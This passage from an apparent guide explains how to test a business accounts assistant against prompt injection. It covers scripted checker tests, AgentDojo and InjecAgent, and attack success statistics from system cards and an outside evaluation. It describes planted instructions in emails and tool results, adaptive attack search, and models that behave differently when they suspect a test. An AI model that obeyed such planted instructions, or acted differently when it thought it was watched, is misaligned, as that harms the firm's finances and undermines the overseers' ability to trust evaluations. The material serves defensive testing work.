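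| The checker returns an error or an unreadable reply | The action stops | The software treats a missing verdict as permission |
| The supplier list is missing | Every payment stops | The lookup treats a missing record as a match |
| The prompt no longer contains rules 1 to 3 | Forbidden payments and emails still stop | At least one rule still depends on the model |
| The manager doesn't answer | The payment stays on hold | The software treats silence as consent |
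| The amount changes after the manager approves it | The payment needs a new approval | An approval covers more than the manager read |

For most of these tests, the builder should replace the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action, such as a payment of 95 euros to Kestrel. A well-trained model seldom makes such a request, so a test with the real model could end before the checker has to refuse anything. A script also gives the same result every time and runs in seconds, so it is practical to repeat the tests after every code change.

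The fourth test should use both the script and the real model. If the builder deletes rule 1 from the prompt and the checker still blocks Kestrel's payment, code is enforcing the rule. Deleting rule 4, about discretion, should show that only the manager's approval prevents an indiscreet email.

The builder should also run the attacks with the real model and a checker that allows everything. If forbidden payments then go through, the attacks are strong enough to test the checker. If none do, the model is resisting the attacks by itself, and a perfect result with the checker on is no evidence that the checker works.

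### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Builders can start with public benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which researchers have used to test most of the defences in earlier sections. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes how AgentDojo scores an agent. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with several attacker goals, making 949 pairs, and places the attacker's text in something the agent will read, such as an email. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. That goal usually requires a particular tool call with the right arguments, so a transfer of the wrong amount may not count as a successful attack.

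AgentDojo measures the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. InjecAgent is simpler and doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task. Each of its 1,054 cases gives the agent a tool result that already contains a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tools. Both benchmarks mostly test planted instructions, so a good score on either is weak evidence that an agent can handle false data with no instruction attached, such as a wrong account number on an invoice.

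By 2026, some models could easily resist the fixed attack texts that come with such benchmarks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models' scores on most public prompt injection benchmarks were too close to perfect to distinguish one model from the next. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compared six fixed texts on AgentDojo with an automated search that wrote a new text for each pair.

| Model | Most successful fixed text | Automated search |
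|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The search could make up to 260 attempts at each pair, which explains part of the gap. It also succeeded in 21.9 percent of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, where the fixed texts never worked. None of these is a leading model now, but the gap supports Nasr and colleagues' case for testing with adaptive attackers. For the accounts assistant, such an attacker should know the firm's rules and the checker's code, see which attempts failed, and be able to forge values as well as plant instructions.

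With three of the four models in the table, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent also completed more of the user's tasks under the search's attacks than without an attack. GPT-5-nano's completion rate rose from 80.4 to 90.2 percent because the search favoured texts that let the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's. A high completion rate under attack therefore does not show that the agent ignored the attacker.

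AgentDojo and InjecAgent remain useful for comparing two defences against the same attacks and for quickly checking an agent after a change. An agent that fails an old, fixed attack has a serious weakness, but passing is only weak evidence that it is secure.

### Why 17.8 percent became 78.6 percent and not 100

AI companies publish their own test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, reports that prompt injections succeeded at very different rates in different settings. The attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts. None succeeded in coding tasks, even with 200 attempts per scenario. The results below are for tasks where the model used a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on.

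| | One attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With extra safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{200} \approx 1 - 10^{-17}$$

which is 100 percent for any practical purpose. Eight attempts would be enough to pass 78.6 percent. The actual figure is lower because the scenarios are not equally vulnerable. If there are $m$ scenarios, and an attempt on scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected share that give way within $n$ attempts is

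$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

A scenario whose $p_i$ is zero adds nothing to this sum, however large $n$ is.

The February card doesn't state the number of scenarios alongside these results, but the July card for Claude Opus 5 describes a computer-use test with 14, and every 200-attempt figure in the February results is a multiple of one fourteenth. If the February test also had 14 scenarios, 78.6 percent is 11 of them, the other three resisted every attempt, and the safeguards raised the number that resisted to six.

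The 17.8 percent is thus an average over scenarios in which attacks succeed often, rarely or never. A firm has only its own scenario and can't tell from the average which kind it has. Even 200 failed attempts don't prove that a scenario is safe, since an attack with a 1 percent chance of success would fail 200 times in a row about 13 percent of the time. Fourteen scenarios are also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from real tasks, 11 out of 14 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 49 and 95 percent.

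Anthropic expects lower attack success rates in ordinary use, because Shade was tuned against Claude models, the scenarios were simplified and the model could always find the planted text. An attacker who sends 200 versions of an email to one design firm also risks discovery, though they could instead send one version to 200 firms.

### Newer models and a stronger attacker

The zero result for coding depended on the attacker. In July, a version of Shade trained on earlier Claude models succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results for both versions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least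 one attempt succeeded. All the models had extended reasoning turned on.

| Setting and attacker | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade, with a scan of tool results | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
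| Graphical interface, Shade | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Web browser, attacks first developed on Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |
| Web browser, the same attacks, with auto mode | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In February, coding looked safer than graphical interfaces. By September the order had reversed, partly because Gray Swan had built a stronger version of its attacker, Shade, for coding. A low published attack success rate is therefore a poor reason for a builder to choose a setting. The stronger version had 200 attempts at each scenario and had trained on the same 40 scenarios, conditions Anthropic considers much more permissive than real attackers would face. Scanning tool results sharply reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but at least one attempt still succeeded in nearly every scenario.

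Some of these results describe a different model from the one in the column heading. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, they can pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the rest, because the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The practical lesson for builders is to log which model answers each request and to test any fallback model too.

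Test settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. In the July card, Opus 5 "without thinking" had a success rate of 0.39 percent on graphical tasks. In September, with the setting corrected, the rate was 3.57 percent, though the September tests also included the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks that people wrote in public competitions, and the July card reports how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The rate was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The September card uses a larger set of scenarios and attacks, on which the rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8 percent. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0 percent, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2 percent. The competitions had not targeted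 these models, which makes the comparison fairer, but the other companies' models may have had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's published figures have used a different scale from Anthropic's. VentureBeat reports that, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a robustness score against known attacks on *connectors*, which link a model to outside services. A higher score is better, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

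### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

As part of its evidence for auto mode, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. According to Anthropic, the testers wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times on each model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a data leak or financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

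A result of zero still leaves room for a positive rate. If attacks succeed with probability $p$ and the $n$ attempts are independent, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 720 independent attempts on one model, the bound is about 0.4 percent. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same planted text and task, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would have only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4 percent. The right figure is somewhere between the two. Testing three models doesn't tighten the bound much, because they all face the same 72 scenarios.

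Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for the newer models or auto mode. Johann Rehberger's later attack on auto mode was not among the 72 scenarios. Crosley reports that one variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another, and that each step looked reasonable on its own. These samples are too small to establish a general rate, but they show that the zero result didn't hold for every kind of attack.

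The evaluation is also a weak test of auto mode itself. When Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models with permission checks bypassed, attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the difference between two successes and zero could easily be chance.

The same attacks got past the model much more often in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol and full access, they succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03 percent). With Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, they succeeded in 42 of 720 (5.83 percent). This is good evidence that the reviewer blocked many attacks that the model had failed to resist. The 42 successes could have come from anywhere between five and 42 scenarios, and a builder would need to know how many. OpenAI released a new version of the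 reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the current rate may be different.

Anthropic's September browser test is more informative about auto mode for the same reason. Against Fable 5.1, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. Against Fable 5, 6.04 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and only one attempt succeeded with auto mode. Auto mode combines a scan of tool results with a judge model, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. If the 110 scenarios are independent but the attempts within each one are not, the upper bound on the success rate against Fable 5.1 with auto mode is about 2.7 percent.

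The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute found none in CodeIPI, but the test has only ten harmless samples, alongside 35 with an injection. If each sample counts once, an actual false-alarm rate of up to 26 percent would be consistent with that result. To check that legitimate payments are rarely blocked, a builder needs to test far more than ten ordinary invoices, and can take them from the firm's past records.

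### How much testing the accounts assistant needs

The builder would need 299 independent scenarios with no failures to bring the upper bound below 1 percent. Few small firms will write that many, and 299 versions of one forged invoice would not count as independent. The scripted tests of the checker take much less work. The code returns the same verdict every time it gets the same call and records, so one run settles each case. The builder can test the three original rules mainly with scripts and use the more laborious attacks on whatever still depends on the model, such as the amount it reads from an invoice.

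The model, unlike the checker, may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An assistant that notices that the bank is an imitation might treat every email with unusual care, then be less careful when the bank is real. The builder can reduce this risk by filling the test inbox with copies of old invoices and giving the imitation tools the same names and replies as the real ones.

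A new model, an extra tool or an edited prompt can change what the assistant does, so the builder should rerun the attacks after each change. Once the assistant is in use, the program that searched the imitation ledger can search the real one each night for payments to accounts not on the supplier list.
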